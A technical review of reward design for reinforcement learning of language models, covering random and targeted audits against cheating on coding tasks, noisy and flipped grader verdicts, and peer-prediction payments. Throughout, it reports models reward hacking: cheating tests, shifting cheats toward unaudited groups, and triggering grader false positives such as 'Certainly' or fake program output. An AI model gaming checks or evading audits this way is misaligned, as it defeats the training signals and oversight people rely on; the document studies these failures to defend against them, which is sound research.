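Random audits with the same penalty failed to stop cheating, as expected from Becker's arithmetic. In LeetCode, a cheat earned 3.5 if it escaped and −2.5 if the auditor caught it. With a third of accepted answers audited, cheats averaged about 1.5, while an honest failure earned 0.5. The auditor would have had to check more than half of the accepted answers at random to make cheating worse on average than an honest failure. At the end of training, 36–52% of answers were cheats when the auditor chose groups at random, compared with 53% without audits and close to zero in all three runs with targeted audits. The targeted design also used about half as many checks, because its budget was a share of accepted answers and shrank as cheating disappeared.

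A much larger penalty did not reliably stop cheating under random audits. In another LeetCode experiment, the researchers audited 40% of answers and gave a caught cheat −11.5, so that cheats earned −2.5 on average, the same as under a full audit with the ordinary penalty. Cheating persisted in both runs that audited whole groups chosen at random. With single answers chosen at random, it disappeared in one run and ended at 13.7% in the other. Whole-group audits do badly here because normalization cancels the size of the penalty. If all the accepted answers in a group are cheats, any penalty that puts them below the honest failures produces the same advantages.

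The average update usually predicted whether cheating would disappear. Before comparing outcomes, the researchers calculated whether each design's average update from the starting model would increase or decrease cheating. This direction correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether cheating would fall below 2% of answers or stay at 10% or more. For 16 of the 39 runs, they recorded the prediction before training, and 13 of those predictions were correct.

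### Whether the noise itself costs accuracy

Reducing cheating does not by itself make a model better at solving problems. In Countdown-Code, both unbiased corrections cut cheating to about 2% of answers or less in every run, but the models trained with them solved fewer new problems than the model trained with targeted audits. The table shows the accuracy difference in percentage points on 1,000 test problems.

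| Design | Accuracy compared with targeted audits, by run | Answers checked in first run |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties on single answers | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 | 1,341 |
| Weighted correction of group advantages | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 | 1,429 |
| The same correction, with audits spread by number of accepted answers | −1.2 | 1,498 |
| Every accepted answer checked | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 | 5,089 |

The targeted design used 1,403 checks in the first run. In the second run, it solved about 52% of the problems, compared with about 41% for weighted penalties.

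The correction of group advantages is best compared with the full audit, which has the same average update for any given batch of answers but no randomness from the choice of groups. If the average update had caused the correction's loss of accuracy, the full audit should have lost accuracy too. It stayed within about two points of the targeted design in all three runs, so the loss must come from the noise that partial auditing adds.

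A test that changed only how the audits were spread supports this. Li and colleagues kept the correction unbiased but made audits more likely in groups with few accepted answers, using weights that reduce the variance. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points in the only run they tried. They chose the weights using 5,250 trusted checks that do not count toward the budget.

Unfinished answers do not explain the gap. Some models had started to write long answers that hit the length limit, but very few of these were correct when the limit was extended. With weighted penalties, for example, 9 of 1,779 were. Normalization does not explain the gap either. The targeted design used it and the weighted penalties did not, but the targeted design became even more accurate without it.

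Li and colleagues say they have not identified which part of the noise is harmful. They also clipped gradients and used an adaptive optimizer, so the training steps may have been biased even when the gradients were not. The pattern resembles what Wang and colleagues found with rare, severe fines, where undeserved reward fell by half but the answers barely improved.

In LeetCode, correcting the group advantages did about as well as the targeted design. It cut cheating below 0.2% of answers in two runs and to 3.4% in the third, and accuracy on new problems differed by at most one point. This small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the noise was harmless, because accuracy on this task hardly changed under any design. Even the models that cheated on at least half of the new problems solved about as many as the others did.

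The unbiased correction of group advantages did better than targeted audits when checks were scarcest. With 10% of accepted answers audited in LeetCode, targeted audits with the ordinary penalty left cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs, while the correction reduced it to 0.8% in one run. Targeted audits with a penalty of −11.5 cut cheating to 2% about halfway through training, but it rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten steps when the researchers continued the run.

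### Partial coverage and occasional trusted labels

Training needs some trusted information if the cheap check cannot distinguish cheating from correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that no method that uses only the cheap check's verdicts is guaranteed to reduce cheating without also reducing correct answers. This is because the same verdicts are compatible with opposite assumptions about which accepted answers are wrong, and an update that removes cheats under one assumption removes correct answers under the other.

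Another experiment measured how much auditing a small language model needs. The half-billion-parameter model had to rewrite a sequence of digits according to rules, and a partial check covered only some of the result. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of answers that passed this check from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Moya and colleagues used audits to estimate the direction in which cheating becomes more likely, weighting each caught cheat by the inverse of the audit probability. After each GRPO step, they moved the model away from that direction. In one version, they first removed the part of the correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate.

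| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers, direct correction | Correct answers, adjusted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |

The figures are averages over five runs. With the adjusted correction, auditing a quarter of accepted answers took about 72 checks per run instead of 293 and lowered accuracy by only two points. The adjustment made the model accurate sooner but did not raise its final accuracy.

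This result does not show that large weighted penalties are safe. Moya and colleagues rescaled every correction to a length based on the ordinary training step, so a rare catch with a large weight could not produce a huge update. They also always audited at least a quarter of accepted answers, and the task was small and regular.

The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues had to adapt it because the original rule ruined the model within one step. In their single run with the adapted version, cheating rose to 65% of answers, compared with 15% under the direct correction. Both versions of the method still reward cheating and rely on a separate correction to outweigh that reward. The correction may be too weak when the reward for cheating is large.

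A designer can also concentrate the trusted checks in certain training steps. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which models had learned to trigger a grader's false positives. When progress would otherwise have stalled, using a fully trusted grader in every tenth step was enough to keep the models improving, though more slowly. Training that would otherwise have collapsed required the trusted grader in every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that triggered the errors. This is expected if the trusted steps only withhold the reward, because a wrong answer with that feature still earns 1 in every other step, an average of 0.5, while other wrong answers earn nothing.

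The choice of what to check can matter as much as the number of checks. Gupta and Joshi also report that models trained to agree with the majority of their own answers can collapse when the majority is wrong. Trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented this collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Trusted checks can also help indirectly. In another experiment in the survey, researchers sent about 10% of a rule-based grader's rejections to a second model, which let them estimate how often the grader rejected correct answers. Correcting the update for that error rate raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2.

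### Audits that the model can anticipate

An audit scheme is unbiased only if the average reward is right for every kind of answer the model can distinguish. Suppose again that a bluff earns 1 and deserves 0, and that the designer audits 10% of answers and subtracts 10 from the reward of each caught bluff. Now suppose the designer audits only questions with published solutions, which make up half the total and which the model can recognize. The audit probability is then 20% for those questions and zero for the rest.

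A bluff earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 on questions with a published solution and always earns 1 on the others. The overall average is still 0, as the designer intended, but the model will learn to answer truthfully on the first kind of question and bluff on the second.

The model's knowledge of the audit probability does not by itself bias the reward. Suppose the designer audits 20% of one kind of question and 2% of the other, and divides each correction by the probability that applied. A bluff then earns 0 on average for both kinds, which is what it deserves. The difference between 20% and 2% affects only the noise, which is much greater for the rarely audited questions. Moya and colleagues point out that this weighting must use known probabilities, and that the guarantee does not cover answers with no chance of an audit.

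If the model could tell which answers the designer would audit, each answer's audit probability would be 1 or 0, and no weight could correct for the unaudited ones. The model would be like a bidder who knows how an auction's random choices turned out. The designer can prevent this by waiting until the model has answered before deciding at random whether to audit, and by leaving no hint in the question.

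Targeted audits are easier to exploit than random ones because they follow a rule. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that audited an answer whenever the small reward model scored it well above a second small model from another family. The share of answers audited rose from 5% to 8.2% during training because the two models disagreed more often. The win rate was 0.731, the highest of any partial audit, but the improvement per thousand audits was about the same as with random audits (0.0026 compared with 0.0028).

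They also looked for signs that the model was avoiding the rule, using a method economists use to study taxpayers who report incomes just below a threshold. The excess of answers just below the audit threshold was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference is −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only a hint of avoidance. The overall audit rate rose, so the model was not evading audits on a large scale.

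Li and colleagues saw a larger shift in LeetCode. In runs where a caught cheat received the same reward as an honest failure, they audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers at each step. Cheating spread, and the share of cheats in groups with at least 12 accepted answers out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. By then, auditing the chosen groups was no more likely to find cheats than auditing random ones. The model did not have to know the audit rule, because training reinforces whatever kind of cheating escapes the audit. With the stronger penalty, cheating disappeared within about ten steps, before it could spread to the unaudited groups.

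Even a random audit can be no better than the trusted check it uses. Li and colleagues treat that check as reliable and warn that if it had blind spots, training would push a model toward them. Inverse-probability weighting would reproduce the check's mistakes, because the weighted rewards have the same average as the rewards from running the check on every answer.

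## Randomized and error-prone graders

Audits choose at random which answers to check, but the grader itself can also be random. A language model used as a judge samples its verdict, so it may accept an answer once and reject it the next time. A designer may pick a grader at random from a pool, pick one item at random from a scoring rubric, or use the score as the probability of giving a fixed reward. An error-prone grader may flip some of its verdicts by chance.

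All of these rewards can be truthful in expectation. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it.

### Shared and separate draws

Suppose the reward for answer i in a group is

rᵢ + s + eᵢ,

where s is a random shift drawn once for the whole group and eᵢ is a random error drawn separately for each answer. RLOO and GRPO subtract an average of the group's rewards, so s cancels in every advantage. It does not change the group's standard deviation either. The separate errors remain, and they add noise with a variance of 2 · Var(e) to the difference between any two answers.

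The designer can often choose whether to draw one grader for the whole group or a separate grader for each answer. Suppose a lenient grader gives a true answer 0.9 and a false one 0.7, while a strict grader gives them 0.5 and 0.3. With one grader for the group, the true answer always leads by 0.2. With separate draws, the false answer gets the lenient grader and the true answer gets the strict one in a quarter of cases, and the false answer then leads by 0.2. The true answer's average lead is 0.2 under both schemes.

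A shared draw cancels differences in leniency, but not disagreements about which answer is better. Suppose a confident falsehood scores 0.1 higher than the true answer on each of two rubric items, and the true answer scores 0.5 higher on a third. Averaged over the items, the true answer scores 0.1 higher. But if the designer draws one item per group, and the group has one answer of each kind, standard-deviation normalization makes a 0.1 lead count as much as a 0.5 lead. The falsehood then gets the higher reward in two draws out of three. Scoring both answers on all the items and averaging the scores before normalization avoids this.

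### Paying a score as a lottery ticket

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui proposed paying participants by lottery in experiments on beliefs. A participant wins a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than a random number. With squared error, the chance of winning equals the Brier reward, so attitudes to risk should not affect the report.

A gradient learner is already risk-neutral in its average update, so this protection doesn't help it and adds noise. For the 70% event, the Brier reward for a truthful report has an average of 0.79 and a variance of 0.034. The lottery gives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the Brier reward, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.79, but the variance rises about fivefold, to 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166.

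The increase is larger when the learner compares two reports on the same event, because the lottery adds randomness that can differ between the reports. The table compares reports of 0.7 and 0.8, whose average rewards differ by 0.01. The last column shows how many events it takes for this gap to equal one standard deviation.

| Payment | Variance of the difference | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.0084 | 84 |
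| Lottery, same random number for both reports | 0.080 | 800 |
| Lottery, separate random numbers | 0.237 | 2,400 |

Lottery payments can, however, reduce the bias from standard-deviation normalization. With two answers per question and separate draws, the rewards differ only when one answer wins and the other loses, and the difference is then always 1. Because these differences are all the same size, normalization doesn't distort their relative sizes, and the average advantage is proportional to the difference in Brier reward. In large groups, the bias returns in a weaker form. Bereket and Leskovec's formula implies that closely spaced reports on the 70% event would settle near 0.90 instead of climbing to the top of the scale. This is only a calculation, and a training run could test it.

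### What people do under lottery payments

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized scoring rule on students who already knew the correct answer. They told each student the chance that a randomly selected urn was red, then asked for that chance and ran a lottery for $8 whose odds depended on the report. If the chance was 80%, a student who reported it truthfully won 84% of the time, and one who reported 70% won 83% of the time.

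One group of participants learned that truthful reporting maximized their chance of winning, and saw the odds for every report they considered. They often misreported, usually toward 50%. In the 2020 working-paper version of *Belief Elicitation*, Danz and colleagues found that participants with this information had an error rate of over 40% and that only 15% of them were consistently truthful. Participants who saw no odds made far fewer false reports and showed no systematic bias.

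Other groups helped to identify the cause. Giving participants a calculator that combined the odds removed the pull toward 50%, but many reports were still false. Participants who learned the odds only through feedback after each round made few false reports at first, but their rate gradually rose to that of the fully informed group. When the researchers offered the same lotteries without asking about beliefs, most participants did not choose the lottery with the highest chance of winning. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias toward the center.

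The lottery may still be better than paying people the Brier reward directly, as it was in earlier experiments that Danz and colleagues cite. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which methods with truthful incentives did not always produce better data than unpaid questions.

These results are weak evidence about gradient learners, because participants may want to hedge and a policy-gradient update involves no such preference. A participant who moves from 80% to 70% lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue.

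### When a grader flips verdicts

Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, a right answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The reward gap is therefore

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

The average reward is FPR + J · r, where r is the intended reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), FPR is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and J is the share of right answers it accepts minus FPR. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7. Subtracting the group average removes FPR and leaves the difference between r and its group average, multiplied by J. Right answers therefore earn more than wrong ones on average as long as J is above 0. At 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0, wrong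 answers earn more.

A small J preserves the order of the answers but makes that order hard to detect. If the grader flips 40% of verdicts in both directions, J is 0.2, and it takes 12 verdicts on each of two answers for the expected gap between their average scores to equal one standard deviation. If it flips 49%, J is 0.02, and it takes about 1,250 verdicts on each.

Grader noise that preserves the ranking of answers can still change which stated confidence earns the most reward. Suppose a model states its confidence and earns a Brier reward based on the grader's verdict. Its expected reward is highest when it states the chance that the grader accepts the answer. That chance is FPR + J · p, where p is the chance that the answer is right, FPR is the grader's false positive rate, and J is its true positive rate minus FPR. If the grader flips 10% of verdicts in both directions, a model that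 is right 90% of the time earns the most by stating 82%. If the designer knows the error rates, replacing the verdict y with (y − FPR)/J in the Brier formula makes 90% the best confidence to state again.

### Training with flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the boundary at J = 0 by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems graded by unit tests. They randomly flipped the verdict on each answer, independently of the others, at different rates for right and wrong answers. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

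| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The change from learning to unlearning came where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training, because in their idealized model any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the runs with noisy graders were still behind when training ended.

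Their theory also does not explain the two rows with a J of 0.3. It predicts that errors eventually disappear faster when the grader has no false negatives, but the model trained with such a grader did worse. Normalization may partly explain this. Early in training, a grader that rejects most answers produces rewards with a smaller spread, so dividing by the spread strengthens the update. I calculate that for a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the average push toward right answers is about a quarter stronger with the stricter grader.

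Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and flipped the reward for every answer to some questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards, and to 72.0% when they flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Training failed when they flipped the rewards on 50% of questions, where J is 0.

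In another experiment, they rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before declining. Most of this model's improvement to 72% therefore did not require a reward for correct answers. Models from other families may tolerate noise less well. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

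### Flipping answers together or separately

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected separate flips for each answer to do little harm beyond slowing training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two directly and found the opposite. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In each of four conditions, they flipped 10% of the test results in a different pattern, so an answer that passes a share r of its tests earns 0.1 + 0.8r on average in all four. The table shows the best reward on 90 other problems, scored without flips.

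| Results flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no flips) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, all answers to a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, all answers to a question | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Separate flips caused a drop of 3 to 5 points, and shared flips caused a drop of at most about 1.5. Several of these figures come from only one or two runs.

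When a flip reverses every result in a group, it changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. With a flip probability of p, the average advantage is therefore (1 − 2p) times the correct one, even with normalization. At a flip probability of 10%, 90% of groups are unaffected. If the grader instead flips each answer's result independently at the same rate, only 19% of groups of 16 contain no errors. Normalizing the partly flipped groups no longer gives a simple multiple of the correct advantages.

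Separate flips also create noise where there should be no update. If all 16 answers are right, a shared flip leaves their rewards equal and every advantage at zero, but a separate flip of one answer gives that answer an advantage of −3.75. These flips affect all right answers equally often, so they don't favor any particular one. As the model improves, though, more groups consist entirely of right answers, and these noisy updates become more common.

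Even shared flips lowered scores at higher rates. At flip rates up to 20%, the Qwen model's average over two late evaluations was within 1 point of its result without flips, although the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the best score fell by 8.3 points. At 50%, the best score was 0.60, still above the untrained model's 0.49. The researchers did not flip the penalty for missing code, so the model could still learn the required format.

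### Corrections for known error rates

When training includes a KL penalty, grader noise changes the final policy as well as the speed of learning. Without reward normalization, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(J/β), where J is the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers and β is the penalty's weight. Suppose a model starts out right 20% of the time and β is 0.25. The optimal policy is right 93% of the time with a perfect grader, but only 36% of the time with one that flips 40% of its verdicts, however long training lasts.

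El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved a similar result for GRPO with normalization. As long as J is positive, the model ends up better than it started, but worse than it would with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in this study, depending on the model. The runs had no clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping may explain part of the loss.

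A designer who knows the error rates can also use the corrected verdict (y − FPR)/J as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derives a correction of this kind. The correction adds no information. If the error rates are the same for every question, the baseline already removes FPR, and dividing by J has the same effect as raising the learning rate. When 40% of verdicts are flipped, dividing by J multiplies the reward gap by 5 and the variance by 25.

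The correction is more useful when there is a KL penalty, because it restores the intended balance between reward and penalty. The correction also helps when error rates differ between questions, since uncorrected training gives too little weight to questions that the grader judges poorly. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models from labeled examples, and their correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction by Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders.

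These methods assume that a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the answer key contained a model's own wrong answers, and a correction failed even when it used the true error rates. Such errors stay the same each time a question returns, so the model is repeatedly rewarded for the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

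### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic grader errors. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the answer is correct, but not on the question or the answer's wording. Systematic errors do depend on the question or wording, as when a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A model can change how often systematic errors occur by changing what it writes.

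They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using graders that made both kinds of error. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
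| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid the formula marker, so rejecting it did little damage. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to evade the language detector by repeating words.

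The false positives did more damage because the models learned to produce them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote something resembling a program and invented the output. A right answer never earned less than a wrong one, but a wrong answer with the trigger also earned 1, so J was 0 among answers with the trigger and 1 among the rest. The grader's average J before training depended on how rare the trigger was, and did not predict what would happen once the trigger became common.

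To predict the damage, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. They used 51 three-token phrases as triggers, each in its own training run. Answers containing "Reason step by" or "Let me verify" were worse than average, but "Reason step by" was about twice as common. Accuracy fell to 2% with "Reason step by" as the trigger. With "Let me verify", it reached 89% because the model learned to solve the problems before the phrase could spread.

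Training with a grader that makes fewer errors can even produce less accurate models. Models ended up less accurate when the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, although the one-sided grader made fewer errors at first. Its one-sided errors may have pushed the models toward systematic over- or underestimates.

Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers unreliable. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect grader.

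Randomness helped here by restoring a reward gap. A wrong answer with the trigger now earned 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while a right answer still earned 1. But even 0.5 was more than the models' ordinary answers averaged at first, when about four in five were wrong. Accuracy presumably rose before the trigger could spread, as certificates had to improve before bluffing took over in the experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov.

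Models also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was susceptible to phrases that typically open a line of reasoning. By the end of training against this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some systematic errors are harder to exploit. Incomplete tests for a set of Python problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems.

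### Sampled judges and panels of judges

A language-model judge that samples its verdict gives random rewards, like the lottery. If it accepts a true answer with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.6, the expected difference in reward is 0.2. Averaging 10 verdicts on each answer reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.2, the same size as the gap itself. A designer who can read the judge's probabilities can remove this noise by using them as rewards.

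Making the judge deterministic, so that it always gives its more likely verdict, can remove the gap or widen it. Here the deterministic judge accepts both answers every time, so it no longer favors the truth as the noisy judge did. If the acceptance probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would widen the gap from 0.2 to 1.

There is little direct evidence on which effect dominates in training. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with two language-model judges, but ran both at temperature 0, which removes sampling. The best reward on the real tests was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, real performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Measuring the effect of sampling would require a comparison that varies only the sampling of the verdict.

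Repeated judging has the same gap in evidence. Using several judges can correct one judge's consistent errors only if the judges' errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, this implies a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would carry only as much information as about 2.3 independent votes. The review found two studies of methods for combining correlated judges, but neither tested them in reinforcement learning.

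Scoring each answer with one judge drawn at random from a panel gives the same average reward as averaging the whole panel's scores, with fewer judgments but more noise. A trick that fools one judge in five would earn 0.2 on average, while an answer that every judge accepts would earn 1. The experiments with unreliable triggers are the closest test of this idea, and they suggest it could work. Random selection would not protect against a trick that fools every judge.

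## Rewards that depend on other learners

The convergence theorems for a single learner assume that each answer's average reward stays the same throughout training. This assumption fails when the reward depends on what other learners report. Peer prediction, for example, rewards a learner according to how its reports relate to those of others, and debate rewards a learner for defeating an opponent in front of a judge. In such settings, truthful answers may get the highest reward while the other learners are truthful and the lowest once they are not.

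### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose Alice and Bob each label a series of programs as correct or buggy. Their honest opinions usually match, because both depend on the program. But paying them for every match would work badly, because they could match every time by calling every program correct.

The correlated agreement payment, which Feng and colleagues study, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. Alice's payment for program t is

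1[her report on t matches Bob's report on t] − 1[her report on t matches Bob's report on t − 1],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two programs are unrelated, so the second term measures matches that are pure luck.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's honest opinions are both "correct" for 50% of programs and both "buggy" for 30%, with the remaining 20% split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. If both report honestly, they agree on 80% of programs. Alice's report matches Bob's previous report with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so her average payment is 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28. The table shows her average payment for other combinations of strategies.

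| Alice's strategy | Bob is truthful | Bob inverts every report | Bob always says "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | +0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Inverts every report | −0.28 | +0.28 | 0 |
| Always says "correct" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each payment is −1, 0 or 1. When both are truthful, its standard deviation is about 0.63, more than twice the average.

If Bob is truthful in a share s of rounds and inverts his report in the rest, Alice earns 0.56 · (2s − 1) more by telling the truth than by inverting. This gap is 0.56 when Bob is always truthful. When he is truthful 60% of the time, the gap falls to 0.11 and takes about 25 times as many rounds to detect. If he is truthful less than half the time, Alice earns more by inverting.

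### Why low regret is not enough

Game theorists often assume that a competent learner has no regret, meaning that over many rounds its average reward is at least close to what the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same reports from others. Feng and colleagues proved that this assumption does not guarantee truthfulness, because for any peer-prediction payment that depends on a fixed number of recent rounds, some pairs of no-regret learners never converge to truthful reporting.

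In the proof, the two learners agree in advance on a sequence of reports that doesn't depend on what they observe. Under the correlated agreement payment, neither need regret this. If Bob's reports don't depend on the programs, Alice's honest report is as likely to match his previous report as his current one, so honesty earns her nothing on average. Always saying "correct" earns her almost nothing either, because the amount subtracted in each round cancels the amount added in the round before.

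Feng and colleagues did prove convergence for a narrower family of learners. Such a learner considers four strategies: telling the truth, inverting every report, always giving one answer, and always giving the other. It tracks how much each strategy would have earned so far, and a fixed rule converts the four totals into probabilities of choosing each strategy. The rule must treat all strategies alike, give higher probabilities to higher totals, and bring the leading strategy's probability close to 1 as its lead grows large. Softmax is one such rule.

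If two such learners receive the correlated agreement payment, with probability 1 they end up either both telling the truth or both inverting it. The theorem assumes that observations are independent across rounds and that either kind of agreement between honest opinions is more likely than either kind of disagreement.

It also needs a condition that the researchers added after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the convergence claim in the 2022 version. When one strategy leads by x, the learner's chance of choosing another must be at most q(x), where q never increases and has a finite integral from 1 to infinity. The lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the condition keeps the expected number of later deviations finite. If the chance fell only as 1/x, the learner would become almost certain to choose the leading strategy in any given round but could keep deviating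 from it forever.

### How agreement reinforces itself

The totals for the two constant strategies always stay between −1 and 1, and the totals for truth and inversion always add up to zero. The proof therefore only has to track two numbers, Alice's total for truth and Bob's.

First, the learner can never end up choosing only the constant strategies. At least one of truth and inversion always has a total of at least zero, and the learner chooses that strategy with a probability of at least one in four.

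Next, suppose Alice's total strongly favors truth while Bob's strongly favors inversion. Their reports usually disagree, so both lose money on their preferred strategies, and the totals move back toward zero until they no longer strongly favor opposite strategies.

From any less extreme position, both totals have some fixed chance of strongly favoring the same strategy within a limited number of rounds. The chance may be tiny, but the learners get unlimited attempts.

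Once both totals strongly favor truth, Alice and Bob each raise the other's expected reward for truth by reporting truthfully, so both totals grow on average. If the totals start high enough, the chance that bad luck ever reverses them is arbitrarily small. The same argument applies to inversion.

A language model trained by policy gradient is outside this family, because it learns only from the answers it samples. The drift of two gradient bandits choosing between truth and inversion is still easy to calculate. Alice's parameter for truth rises by an average of

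η · a · (1 − a) · 0.56 · (2s − 1)

per step, where η is the learning rate, a is her probability of telling the truth and s is Bob's. If both start above 50%, each pulls the other toward the truth, and the pull on each strengthens as the other becomes more truthful. A pair that starts below 50% drifts toward inversion.

Feng and colleagues also simulated several learners for 800 rounds, but they caution that the simulations do not verify the theorem. The code drew observations from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions, and the measure of convergence also counted pairs that settled on the same uninformative report.

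### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used a payment that makes truth less dependent on what the peers do. One model answers questions, and three others judge each answer right or wrong. For each pair of judges, the method splits a batch of questions in two and computes a score for each part:

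(number both call right) × (number both call wrong) − (number only the first calls right) × (number only the second calls right).

The reward is the product of the two scores. If one judge's verdicts are unrelated to the other's, the reward averages zero. If a judge reverses a share f of its honest verdicts at random, its expected reward is multiplied by (1 − 2f)², so reversing 10% reduces it by 36%. If each judge uses one strategy for the whole batch, honesty gives at least as high an expected reward as any other strategy, whatever the peers do. However, reversing every verdict gives the same expected reward, and if a peer chooses its verdicts by coin flip, the expected reward for honesty is zero.

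Chen and colleagues also proved that judges who update their policies by a form of gradient ascent converge to the truthful equilibrium. The proof assumes that their policies stay close to a truthful one, in a region where the reward is concave, so it does not show that judges who start far from a truthful policy would reach one.

In the experiments, the method adjusted the judges' probabilities for their verdicts over ten iterations, without changing any model's weights. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the three judges' accuracies rose from 83%, 57% and 60% to between 85% and 86%. The majority vote reached 87.0%, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. The similar final accuracies suggest that the judges reached a consensus, which was mostly right because they had started mostly right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options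 each, the majority vote was right only 22.5% of the time.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did train weights. Their method scores an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another participant's answer to the same question:

log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

If the participants and the expert share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest, informative answers are provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. A second theorem relaxes this condition for large and varied groups.

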